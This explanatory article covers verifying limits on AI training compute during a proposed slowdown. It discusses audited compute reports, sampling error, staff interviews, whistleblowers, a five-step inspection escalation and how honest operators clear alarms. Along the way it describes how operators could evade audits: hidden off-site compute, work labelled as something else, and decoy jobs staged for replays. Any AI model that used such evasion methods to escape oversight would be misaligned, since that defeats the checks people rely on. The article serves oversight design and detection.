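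The company would convert different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI and human reviewers to sort jobs by whether they help make models more capable. It would also estimate how much hardware is idle because it is spare, broken or newly installed. Perhaps every two weeks, it would publish a report, checked by an outside auditor, with the totals, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says don't improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry liability, for example through financial disclosures, and expect this to make executives check their companies more thoroughly.

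For the example site, a two-week report would have to account for 16.8 million accelerator-hours: 11.8 million for the chatbot, 3.4 million for the weather work and 1.7 million idle. Lifland gives the auditor two tasks, checking that the visible computing matches the report and that no other computing is hidden. The idle hours need particular care because they are equivalent to about 5,000 accelerators sitting unused for the full two weeks, and that many could reach the draft's limit in six days.

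Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to evade it. Two of the evasions that worry them most can happen without outright lying: using computers outside the company, and labeling capabilities work as something else. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. In their announcement, Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

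By one estimate, additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even against companies trying hard to evade the rules. This figure is a projection for a proposed audit, not a measured error rate. Sampling alone could support such a figure for the computing that the log covers. If an auditor checks 49 accelerator-hours at random and finds every one correctly labeled, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 6% of the logged hours are mislabeled. But the auditor has to be able to recognize a false label, and the sample can't include computers missing from the log.

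If the 6% applied to the example site, the operator could hide the work of 3,000 accelerators. Those accelerators would need 965 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and about 13 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. That pace might be acceptable under the looser limit. Under the draft's limit, the operator would break the agreement in under ten days, before the next two-week report was due.

The same percentage error also covers more accelerators at a larger company. For an operator with 20 such sites, 6% is 60,000 accelerators, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 48 days. An auditor of a large company would need a much smaller percentage error to enforce the same limit.

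The 6% is unrelated to the similar 5.9% limit in the energy study. Without the strict conditions behind that limit, the worst case occurs when declared work fills about 42% of the machine. Reducing declared work below that level leaves less energy use to disguise the training, while increasing it leaves less machine time for training.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features in the chips, network taps and separate sensors. The other three depend on people and include staff interviews and whistleblower channels.

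A hidden frontier training run needs people to write its code, prepare its data and keep thousands of accelerators free for it. Any of these people could tell inspectors what a power meter doesn't record, such as the purpose of the run, where its starting weights came from and which other sites are taking part. Inspectors need the last two facts to calculate the total computation in a run that the operator has split among several sites.

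Interviews would work well alongside the log that Dean and Larsen propose, because the log names an owner for every research job. An inspector could pick entries at random and ask the owners separately what each job did and when it ran. If an owner's account conflicted with the power recording, the inspector would have good reason to replay the job.

If 50 people know about a hidden run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 64%. But their decisions are probably linked, because the operator can choose loyal staff and a government can threaten all of them at once. Kimpson and colleagues point out that interviews and whistleblowing require trust in the operator's personnel. A lack of reports from a guarded military site is therefore weak evidence that no hidden training is happening there.

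Employees' reports can also be false, because of a misunderstanding or a grudge, so inspectors should treat a report as another alarm. Its main advantage is that a false report rarely has the same cause as a false sensor alarm. This advantage disappears if the employee became suspicious only after hearing about the sensor's alarm.

### From a question to a pause

Suppose the meter on the chatbot's supply picks up a steady rhythm that could come from 2,500 accelerators. The inspector can respond in five steps, each more costly or intrusive than the one before:

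1. Ask for an explanation. The inspector first tests the monitoring equipment with known training, then gives the operator a fixed time to reply. The cause could be an unintentional error or a necessary change from the declared work, such as a large batch of offline inference.
2. Replay a sample of the records from the accelerators and hours in question, checking both the results and the time the work should have taken.
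3. Move a sensor closer, from the building's supply to individual racks and then, where possible, to single processors. This can show which machines share the rhythm and whether their current has the brief dips of optimizer updates.
4. Visit the site to count accelerators, trace cables and interview staff. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes challenge inspections that the United States or China could make at random or on suspicion.
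5. Pause the suspicious job. The operator should keep its memory and logs intact, since switching off the machines could destroy the evidence that would identify it.

The early steps can greatly change the odds of cheating. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a five-minute alarm leaves a 9% chance of cheating, so inspectors who paused every job after such an alarm would stop about ten honest operators for each dishonest one. Suppose that in a replay, an honest operator can support its explanation with matching records 95% of the time, and a dishonest one 10% of the time. With these invented rates, a successful replay lowers the chance of cheating to 1%, and a failed one raises it to 63%.

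A hidden run continues while the inspector investigates. Over 20 days, the 2,500 accelerators would perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than 2% of a 10²⁶ limit, so under that limit the inspector could take all five steps in order. But it is well over the draft's limit, so under the draft the inspector might have to request a short pause before finishing the replay. Pausing only the suspicious accelerators would leave 95% of the site running.

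*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if inspectors treat every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and that the checks will deter cheating less if an operator can dismiss any anomaly as a malfunction. The paper recommends learning the usual causes of false alarms through testing, and agreeing beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. The parties would also have to decide what happens if the operator refuses a disclosure, because an operator with legitimate secrets may refuse for the same reason at every stage.

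### How an honest operator can clear itself

An honest operator can prevent many alarms by announcing changes. If the weather office plans to install a new forecasting code, the inspector can record its signature before the office starts using it. The operator should also keep everything needed for a replay.

After an alarm, the operator can offer to rerun the job on the same accelerators while the inspector watches. If the rhythm returns, the job is a plausible cause. A dishonest operator could prepare a harmless job with a similar rhythm for the rerun, so the inspector should choose the job from records that the operator committed to before the alarm.

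The inspector can then add the cleared job to the list of permitted signatures. The job has to go into both sets of reference recordings, because adding it only to the set that fixes the threshold could make the detector miss training, as idle time did in Kimpson's test. The inspector should then repeat the test runs with known training.

Clearing one job doesn't account for the rest of the site, but the operator can leave less to explain. For example, it could put the 5,000 idle accelerators on a separate power supply and switch them off. A meter reading near zero would then rule out training on those machines, though the operator could no longer use them as instant spares.
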